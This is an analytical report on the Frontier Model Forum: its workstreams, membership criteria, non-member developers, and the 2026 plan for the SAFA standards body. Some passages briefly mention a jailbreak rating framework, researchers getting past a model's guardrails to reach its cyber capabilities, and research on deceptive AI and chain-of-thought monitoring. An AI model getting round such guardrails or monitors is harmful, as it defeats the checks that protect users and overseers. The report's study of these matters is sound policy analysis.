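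The Forum still had no separate workstream for chemical weapons in March 2026. When the US government asked about chemical and biological models in late 2024, the Forum based its answer on its biology group's early work.

The Forum also removed the word "safety" from the name of its frameworks workstream, although the subject had not changed. In April 2025 it introduced a series of reports on "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", but the report it published on 18 June was about "Frontier AI Frameworks". The annual report then applied the shorter name to two older briefs, although the Forum's list of publications keeps "Safety" in both titles.

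### The information-sharing agreement

The March 2025 agreement put the Frontier Model Forum's third mandate into practice. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary, "narrowly scoped" exchange of information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, limited to member firms.

The founders had planned much broader information-sharing, with governments and other interested parties taking part. In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels with governments "as needed". Members had also begun to use the agreement for joint work as well as warnings. The update said the Forum had used information from the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either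 legitimate research or an attack.

### The Forum's reasons and the change of vocabulary in government

The Forum has explained its choice of subjects only briefly. Meserole's review of December 2023 describes general concern about powerful new models without singling out any threat. In August 2024 the Forum said it had chosen biology, cyber and AI security "given their importance to public safety". That is a reason to work on them, but it does not explain why other harms should receive less attention.

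In the December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole writes that the Forum has pursued "a singular mission" since its founding, to advance frontier AI safety and security through best practices, science and information-sharing. This is partly right, because the launch announcement included all three activities. But the founders also had a fourth objective, and they did not describe the Forum's purpose as security.

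In 2025 the UK and US governments dropped "Safety" from the names of their AI Safety Institutes. The UK's became the AI Security Institute, and the Forum used the new name in its March 2025 response. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. The Forum had addressed its December 2024 comments to the US institute's staff, but its March 2025 response recommended work by the standards agency and the national laboratories without mentioning the institute by name.

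These changes are part of the background, but they do not prove that governments caused the Forum to rewrite its mission. The biology, cyber and security workstreams existed by August 2024, before either institute changed its name. The US renaming also came after the Forum's March 2025 response, so it cannot explain that response's wording. Political pressure more plausibly explains certain word choices, such as "secure" in a submission to the White House, than the choice of subjects. The Forum and the governments may also have both been responding to models' growing capabilities in biology and hacking.

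### A sensible focus or a retreat

The severity of the harm is a good argument for the narrower mission. A successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and few organisations other than the developers can test whether an unreleased model could assist one. The Forum is also small, and would do little good if it spread its budget over every effect of AI on society. Competing companies can probably agree more easily on refusing to help a terrorist than on what counts as a fair hiring decision.

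A narrow subject also makes shared methods easier to develop. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which the Forum published in late 2026, sets out a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyber capabilities. The scale combines scores for how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of capabilities the jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Companies would find it harder to agree on a scale for a model's effect on an election, because they would first have to agree on which effects were harmful.

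But the difficulty of measuring societal harms does not justify leaving them all out. In its September 2024 comment, the Frontier Model Forum recommended judging CBRN threats by marginal risk, meaning how much more a model helps an attacker than existing tools such as a search engine. For bias, it considered absolute risk more suitable in some cases, because the concern is whether the system is biased at all. A bias test can therefore skip the comparison with existing tools that a weapons test needs. The Forum also told the White House in March 2025 that government has expertise on CBRN threats that "does not exist outside of government", so the Forum's members cannot fully measure their chosen risks alone either.

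The claim that the Forum retreated from societal harms therefore describes the texts fairly, but it overstates what the Forum gave up. The founders never mentioned bias or privacy, and none of the workstreams listed since August 2024 covered them. One exception to the narrow focus is the AI Safety Fund's second round of grants, which included work on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI).

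Loss of human control is a different worry from misuse. A model might act against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop, even without a malicious user, so a focus on misuse can miss this risk. At the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said companies had a responsibility to make sure AI "remains under human control". The founders' research list included interpretability and scalable oversight, which could help people keep that control. Neither appears in the title of any brief or technical report on the Forum's list.

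The Forum has continued to work on the subject, however. The information-sharing agreement gives model autonomy as an example of a capability members should report. The Fund's first grants included funding for research on detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. In January 2026 the Forum published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning whether people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

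This shows continuing interest, but the Forum has done much more on biology, where a standing group of experts has produced a series of briefs and a proposed safety threshold. Neither the mission nor the name of any workstream mentions loss of control. The Forum has not explained in its updates why nuclear security got a workstream and loss of control did not.

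## Who remains outside: smaller, open-weight and Chinese developers

In October 2026, the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its membership page had listed the same six in June 2025. Searches found no report of a company joining or leaving after October 2026, so the membership was almost certainly the same in December 2026.

At least eight well-known developers are not members. The American ones are xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Nvidia, a chipmaker that also trains its own models. Mistral is French, Cohere is Canadian, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai) are Chinese. By October 2026 xAI's website was using the name SpaceXSI, as in *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), but most people still know the company as xAI.

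No source cited here shows whether any of these eight companies applied to join the Forum or was invited, or whether any application was refused or invitation declined. This lack of evidence proves little, because the Forum does not publish applications or refusals. The eight companies are not members, but the evidence does not show that the Forum excluded any of them.

### The capability test in December 2026

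The Forum's published rules allow a rough check of which outsiders could qualify. Its capability test compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so an applicant in early December 2026 had to beat the best model of early December 2025. The best on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.4. The table shows the strongest model from each of five outsiders in Epoch AI's data up to June 2026.

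| Developer | Model | Release date | Weights | Score | Range | Gap to Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | Closed | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 | −0.2 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Open | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 | −0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | Open | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 | −3.7 |
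| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | Closed | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 | −4.5 |

All five score below Gemini 3 Pro, but their ranges overlap with its range, and Alibaba's gap is too small to be meaningful. Epoch AI warns that scores can shift slightly as it adds results, even for models whose data have not changed.

The result also depends heavily on the date of the application. At the end of May 2026 the bar was OpenAI's o3, at 147.1, and all five companies had a model above it. Zhipu's best at the time was GLM-5.1, at 150.7. In August GPT-5 had been out for a year, which raised the bar to 150.0 and put the DeepSeek and xAI models in the table below it. Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot fell below the bar in November, when Gemini 3 Pro had been out for a year. However, Google first offered Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, and the Forum has not explained whether a preview counts as wide deployment. If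 it does not, the bar in early December was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.5, and those three companies passed. On 11 December the bar rose to 154.7, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had then been out for a year.

An applicant in December would have relied on a newer model anyway, and the pace of progress suggests that the best developers outside the Forum had one that was good enough. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A threshold set by year-old models is therefore about 14 points below the current leader. An open model 8 points behind the leader would exceed it by 6 points, and one four months behind by about 9.

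Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also shows developers outside the Forum reaching the frontier. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the frontier had gone "from two labs to six in six weeks". Until June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model that scored 51 or more on the index. Zhipu then reached 51 with GLM-5.2, xAI 54 with Grok 4.5, Meta 51 with Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot 57 with Kimi K3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60. Three of the six developers (Zhipu, xAI and Moonshot) were outside the Forum, and three Forum members (Google, Amazon and Microsoft) were not among the six.

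These scores can be used to test the 12-month rule. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the first closed model to match GLM-5.2 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only 3.4 months earlier. So no model that was a year old in December 2026 had reached 51, and Zhipu, xAI and Moonshot all passed on this index. GLM-5.2 would stop qualifying in March 2027, when GPT-5.4 turns a year old, because the rule requires a model to outperform year-old models, not just match them.

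The Forum also accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities. In an October 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, so it should also beat models that are a year old.

There are good reasons to distrust these passes. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling Epoch AI's figures gives a lag of eight months, which still passes, and a gap of 16 points, which does not.

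Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that the model's results are behind only those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, doubts that the model is as good in practice, and points out that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index is on the existing trend for Chinese models. But the Forum only requires a model to be ahead of the best models of a year earlier, and a model on that trend may still meet this requirement.

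The evidence on Nvidia, Mistral and Cohere is much thinner. *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's own benchmark of tax work, includes seven of the eight outsiders. Grok 4.7 scored 22.3 per cent, GLM-5.3 21.4, Qwen 3.8 Max 20.3 and Kimi K3 13.4. All four beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 10.3 per cent and is three months newer than Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 6.9 per cent, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 4.9 and Mistral Large 3 zero. One narrow benchmark is not conclusive, and a model that lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro might still match or beat Gemini 3 Pro. No comparable score was found for a current Cohere model.

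The next table combines these results with the obstacle that each company would probably meet next.

| Developer | Status | Capability in December 2026 | Likely obstacle after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not a member | Passes | None obvious in the written rules |
| Zhipu | Not a member | Passes | Security and export controls |
| Moonshot | Not a member | Passes | Security, and Anthropic's accusation of copying |
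| Alibaba | Not a member | Probably passes | Security and export controls |
| DeepSeek | Not a member | Unclear; V4 Pro falls short | Security, and accusations of copying |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Doubtful as a developer | Safety documents and review process |
| Mistral | Not a member | Doubtful | Staff time, and suspension of open models |
| Cohere | Not a member | Unknown | Staff time |

A company with a weaker model could also apply as a firm that deploys other developers' models at scale. That route suits the owner of a large cloud business, such as Alibaba, better than it suits Mistral or Cohere.

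### xAI's absence

xAI's absence is the hardest to explain, because the company isn't small, Chinese or committed to open weights for its best models. It has published a safety framework, which would go a long way towards meeting the documentation rule. In May 2026 it also agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts it among "all five major frontier labs" with such an arrangement. The other four are Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them belong to the Forum.

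The government's tests cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, so they fit the Forum's requirement to support third-party evaluations. The Forum also requires support for independent studies of how frontier AI affects society, which xAI would have to show in some other way. The rules leave the Forum's board to judge what counts as a "track record" of safety, and it could decide that a framework and a testing agreement are not enough.

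The simplest explanation for xAI's absence is that it never wanted to join. Personal rivalry may also be part of the reason, though there is no evidence for either explanation. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has sued OpenAI, and OpenAI's representative sits on the board that would consider an application. But Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit on the same board even though they compete fiercely with OpenAI.

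### Smaller firms

The likely fee of $1.5 million over three years would be a burden for Mistral and Cohere, but probably not the deciding factor, since both have raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and could afford it. Membership would still benefit them less than it benefits Google, because a small firm has fewer products to protect and fewer people to act on a warning.

Staff time may cost more than the fee. A company that wanted to contribute to all five of the Forum's workstreams would need specialists in five subjects, and the biology group alone meets every two months. Microsoft can easily spare five people, but a small laboratory might have only one employee who knows about biological weapons, and that person would also be running the company's own tests.

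The capability bar is the most serious obstacle because it keeps rising. The frontier advances by 14 points a year, so an outsider must improve by about that much annually to remain eligible. A company that scored three points above the bar in 2025 and improved by ten points over the following year would no longer qualify in 2026.

Members do not face the same pressure, since the published rules contain no penalty for a member that falls behind. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 154.6 in Epoch AI's data, so it too would have dropped just below the bar on 11 December. Meta had newer models by then and could probably have passed again, but the published rules did not require it to requalify.

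Unlike the small firms, Nvidia could easily pay the fee, and most frontier developers buy its processors. The obstacle to its membership is that its own models do not appear to lead the field. The Forum could still have reason to want it as a member, because a chipmaker knows things about securing large computing clusters that a software company may not.

### Open-weight developers

The Forum's published rules do not exclude companies that release their model weights. Meta joined in May 2024, a month after it released Llama 3-70B for anyone to download. OpenAI and Google have also released open models since then.

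The Forum's members have mostly kept their strongest models closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, and Epoch AI scores them at 140.6 and 150.0 respectively. Meta has also moved toward closed models. Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark as a model that customers reach through Meta's own service. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of their best models, so admitting one of them would be a bigger step than admitting Meta was.

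The main difficulty for open-weight developers is the rule that safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend deployment. They can delay a release, but they can't suspend a model once its weights are public. Being able to delay may be enough, since the rule is worded "delay or suspend". But if, for example, a biologist discovers a month after release that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, the developer of a closed model can block such requests the same day, while anyone with a copy of an open model can keep using it.

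In 2026, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's guardrails to the cyber capabilities of the underlying Mythos model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The controls could work because customers reached the models through company-managed servers. They would have done very little to restrict weights that people around the world had already downloaded.

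Open-weight developers would also get less out of the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, as one of the three categories of information that members exchange. A closed developer that learns of a new jailbreak can quickly fix its service, while an open-weight developer can use the warning for its next model but cannot fix the copies already in circulation. An attacker who has the weights can also remove the safeguards without needing a jailbreak.

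The Forum still has reason to engage with developers outside its membership. Open-weight developers especially need good tests, because their only chance to catch a dangerous capability is before release. Any company can read the Forum's briefs on testing for free and follow them without joining. But outsiders don't see the members' private results, which might show that a certain kind of test misses something important.

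### Chinese developers

The published criteria don't mention nationality either, but a Chinese member is very hard to imagine. The Forum's members exchange details of weaknesses in their own models and of capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. American companies would worry that anything they told a Chinese competitor might reach the Chinese government. US export control law can also apply to technical information. Meserole told Congress that the rules are unclear for six American firms, and admitting a Chinese company would make them much harder to follow.

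A more direct obstacle since 2026 is that members have used the Forum against Chinese developers. In April, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an older and usually stronger one, which costs far less than starting from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when an outsider does it in violation of the developer's terms of service, typically by sending a model huge numbers of requests and collecting the replies.

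The report relies mainly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In February Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities in this way, and OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress. Two of the eight outsiders could therefore hardly join the exchange, because the members were using it to detect their conduct.

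The three companies had both safety and commercial reasons for this work. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, such as the refusal to help someone create a deadly pathogen. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to one of Hindustan Times's unnamed sources. The companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying. This exchange comes closer to protecting the members' market than anything else the Forum is known to do, though a business league may lawfully look after its industry's interests.

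The companies have limited even this cooperation because they are unsure what antitrust guidance allows them to tell one another. The Trump administration has signalled that it is open to such exchanges, and its 2025 AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre partly for this purpose. A government centre might eventually take over the work, which would remove only one of the obstacles to Chinese membership.

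Leaving Chinese developers out has become a bigger problem as their models have improved. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. If the claims of Moonshot, K3's developer, are even roughly accurate, the company now builds models powerful enough that it needs the Forum's warnings, but it receives none of them.

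### Broader groups that outsiders have joined

Five of these eight outsiders have accepted the same public commitments as the Forum's members. Sixteen companies, including all six current members, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. xAI, Mistral, Cohere and Zhipu also signed, and Nvidia added its name later. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the original signatories.

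The companies that signed promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In some ways this commitment is stricter than the Forum's rules, which refer only to "guidelines". But signing cost nothing and gave nobody access to a competitor's secrets, which is probably why Zhipu and OpenAI could both sign. No standing body of companies meets to compare results or follow up with a signatory that does nothing.

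Zhipu's signature helps its case for Forum membership only a little. The documentation rule requires an applicant to have already disclosed its guidelines, so on a strict reading a promise to write them would not be enough. But the Forum admitted Amazon and Meta before either had published a full framework, so Zhipu could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

The AI Alliance is broader still. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies to promote open development of AI. Members do not need to have built a leading model. Meta joined the Forum five months later while remaining in the Alliance. The two bodies do different jobs, since a group as large as the Alliance could not easily keep a serious vulnerability secret.

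Microsoft and xAI both joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which began in July 2026. That makes it less likely that xAI objects to industry groups in general, or that Microsoft refuses to work with xAI. xAI's absence from the Forum probably has a reason more specific to the Forum or to its other members.

### Whether the Forum should stay small

The main argument for a small membership is trust, which the Frontier Model Forum implies when it describes its mandate as creating a "trusted and secure" way to share information. Each new member adds people who could leak a vulnerability. The member firms also face similar risks because they all run large closed models for millions of customers, so a jailbreak that works on one model may well work on the others.

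A small membership also lets the Forum act faster. It took 17 months to reach its information-sharing agreement when it had at most six members, and a dozen companies in several countries would probably have taken longer. Some outsiders have also liked the Forum better for being selective, as SammyDMartin did in 2023 after noticing that Meta was not a founder.

Lack of trust is a strong reason to exclude Chinese developers but a weak reason to exclude xAI. The US government already tests xAI's unreleased models alongside those of four Forum members, and a leak from xAI would be no more likely to reach a foreign government than one from Meta. xAI also runs a closed frontier model as a service, so its risks are similar to those of members, which is another reason to admit it.

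In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation for their own benefit. He was talking about their lobbying, not the Forum, which Meta joined seven months later, but the same concern applies to the Forum. If governments adopt practices that six large companies wrote, those practices will suit companies with large safety teams and closed models. Mistral might then have to comply with a testing standard that it had no part in writing and cannot afford to meet.

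The Forum's entry rules give this worry some support, since outsiders must meet a changing standard that existing members don't have to meet. The distillation exchange adds to the worry. However, the Forum cannot make anyone follow its advice, it publishes its papers for free, and there is no evidence that it has ever turned a competitor away. Its structure creates a risk of entrenchment, but so far nobody has shown that entrenchment has happened.

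The other objection is that a small group cannot influence the developers outside it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seemed to accept a version of this objection in July 2026, when he wanted open-source representatives to help staff a US standards body. The Forum has also conceded part of the point. In February 2026 it said it intended to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

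That plan looks better than admitting more members. The Forum could warn xAI or Mistral about a new jailbreak without giving the company a board seat, asking it for $500,000 or showing it details of another company's model. It could also send a Chinese developer a short notice that a type of biological test misses dangerous knowledge, provided that the Forum's lawyers were satisfied about export controls and the notice did not explain how to misuse a model. Governments already share limited safety warnings with rivals in aviation and public health. The Forum has not yet named any outside company that has received information under the plan.

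## The 2026 plan by three members for a separate standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still belonged to the Forum in October 2026, but by then they were planning a new standards body outside it. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Nearly everything else about the plan, including the body's provisional name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

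### From Google's proposal to the September reports

In June 2026, Google proposed a regulator for frontier AI that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which polices US brokers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", he wrote, to pay for skilled staff and large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times.

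Chris Fall, who directed the government's own testing centre, CAISI, resigned the same month after three months in the job (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

The White House also considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The order stalled, and accounts differ on why. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the two men's opposition may have influenced officials.

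李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. If so, the three companies were not simply trying to avoid oversight. But this account favors the companies and also rests on unnamed sources.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Hassabis backed it the same day and pointed readers to his own proposal for a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cited unnamed sources who said the talks were already under way by then. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, partly corroborated this on the record, saying that OpenAI had been working with the other two companies on AI safety for several weeks, according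 to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) describes the three companies as still "considering" a self-regulatory body.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

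### SAFA's reported tasks and leaders

SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit outside auditors, according to 李. It would also spell out how each company should carry out the safety promises it has already made, which companies have so far interpreted for themselves. Without a common benchmark, an auditor would struggle to say whether a company had kept a promise as loose as some of the White House commitments of July 2023.

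The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. The decision would largely determine SAFA's size, because running tests requires a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models, while accrediting auditors requires only a modest staff.

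SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. People familiar with the plan expected the first round to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, although SAFA's standards could later apply to a developer whose model reached the threshold. It is hard to see how a threshold based on general capability would exclude Meta. In July 2026 Meta had a model that scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, a level Google had not yet reached. The planners may have intended a different measure, or they may have assumed that Meta would refuse to take part.

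The group had discussed several people for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Its possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to ETV Bharat, the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. They had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some candidates may no longer have been under consideration.

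The table compares this plan with the Forum. The SAFA column is based on news reports from September 2026, so the final design could differ.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Voting | One director for each voting member, according to its first tax return | Not reported |
| Testing | Publishes guidance on how to test models | Would support outside tests before release, and might run its own |
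| Incident reporting | Members privately exchange flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Would write common reporting rules for developers |
| Auditors | No published role | Would accredit them |
| Scope | Six member firms, with published entry criteria | Models above a threshold that SAFA would set; membership rules undecided |
| Enforcement | No penalty in its published rules | Not set out |
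| Government role | No seat on the board; the Forum sends advice to agencies | No oversight; division of work with CAISI undecided |

Without government oversight, SAFA would perform some of FINRA's tasks but lack the powers FINRA has under federal law. It could write penalties into a contract with its members or publicly refuse to certify an auditor's work, but a company that objected could leave and keep selling its models.

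### October to December 2026

Searches found no announcement of a SAFA launch by the three companies, and no report of one by a major news organisation, up to 4 December 2026. The companies may have continued working on the plan in private. Meanwhile, other arrangements began to take on some of the work planned for SAFA.

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September, five days after The Information's report on SAFA. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord states that each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is not legally binding and does not name the auditors or specify exactly what they must test.

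SAFA could fill that gap by accrediting auditors, but the companies will probably hire their first auditors before it can do so. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Once a company has an auditor it likes, it has less reason to support accreditation rules that might disqualify that auditor.

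Trump showed little interest in a regulator with its own powers. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a federal Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, so he knows the model the companies want to copy. But Trump had described fears about AI as "a hoax" and insisted that the industry could "self police", according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026).

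The three companies did not always act together that autumn. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments also backed, and promised to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign. Mistral and Cohere, which are not Forum members, signed.

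Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted somewhat different things from standards. On 30 November, both renewed their calls for tighter rules, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. According to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Amodei wrote that the voluntary steps of late September were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for flexible shared standards that would let companies use different methods without disadvantaging the more cautious ones. SAFA could provide such standards. On Amodei's view, it could be useful only until Congress acted, or as part of a system required by law.

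Congress had started to consider such a system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent organisations to check the models. SAFA's accreditation work might fit into either, if the regulator accepted auditors listed by a body that the developers had created. The SAFE AI Act would leave less room for it, because government evaluators would work inside the companies. Most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

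### Where Meta, Microsoft and Amazon stand

Of the Forum's other three members, only Meta has a publicly known position. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. He prefers each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body in charge of all the companies.

Meta nevertheless signed the September accord, which includes outside audits and regular meetings on standards. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Meta therefore appears to accept outside checks but object to a common authority that would judge its models. Its membership in the Forum is consistent with this position, since the Forum has no such authority.

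Searches found no statement about SAFA from Microsoft or Amazon. Neither company signed the accord or appears on the White House's list for the 3 December meeting. The plan would still affect both, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's. If SAFA found a dangerous flaw in a new model and the developer delayed its release, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud customers would have to wait too.

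Microsoft and Amazon's silence is not good evidence that they oppose the plan. Around the start of December, both joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Meta is not on his list of companies behind that statement. Microsoft and Amazon are evidently willing to take public positions with the three SAFA planners, but encryption is an easier subject because it involved no proposal to test their models.

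### Why the three companies did not enlarge the Forum

None of the three companies has publicly explained why the Forum could not do this work. One possibility is that the Forum needs the agreement of all six members and Meta would have refused. Meta's opposition is well documented, but the Forum has not published its voting rules, so it is unclear whether decisions must be unanimous. With one director each, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have three votes, one short of the four needed for a simple majority. The fourth would have had to come from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or the executive director, if he still has a vote.

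The three companies could also have tried to set testing standards through the Forum without every member taking part. The Forum's information-sharing arrangement is a voluntary side agreement, and in April 2026 they were using the Forum to exchange evidence of Chinese firms copying their models. Sharing such evidence requires little of the other members, but standards issued in the Forum's name could embarrass a member that had not agreed to them.

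The Forum's legal form is a weaker explanation. Testing individual companies' models might conflict with the tax rule against serving particular firms, but setting standards for an industry would not. A different type of non-profit would also lack FINRA's power to punish, and the Forum's members could have agreed to penalties for breaking its rules. The reports do not include SAFA's planned legal form, so there is no evidence that tax law influenced the choice.

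A new body can also claim to be more independent. The reported candidates offer some evidence of this motive, since several come from government or research and the list includes officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations. Hassabis's July proposal went further by including independent experts and open-source representatives on the staff. But a respected chief executive does not make an organisation independent if the companies control the budget and can dismiss that person, and SAFA's voting and dismissal rules are unknown. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would also need explaining. The Forum's founders promised a diverse advisory board in 2023 that never appeared, so a list of possible names is weak evidence of independence until the people on it have real powers.

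The plan's reported history better explains why the three companies wanted a separate body. Google had first proposed a regulator under federal oversight, and the Forum could not have become one by adding another workstream. When the White House order stalled, the companies kept much of the plan and dropped the federal part. This explanation fits the known dates and does not depend on a quarrel inside the Forum. Its main weakness is that only unnamed sources support the claim that the White House asked the three companies to act first.

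Money may also have mattered. The Forum's revenue of $3 million in fiscal 2025 would not pay for the large-scale testing that Hassabis described. Expanding the Forum would have meant asking all six members for much higher fees, and one of them, Meta, objects to the purpose. This is only an inference from the figures, since no source cited here reports that the companies discussed it.

OpenAI had already stopped treating the Forum as the only place for joint standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it backs the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. This resembles part of SAFA's planned work, and the companies would need to keep the two bodies from issuing competing tests.

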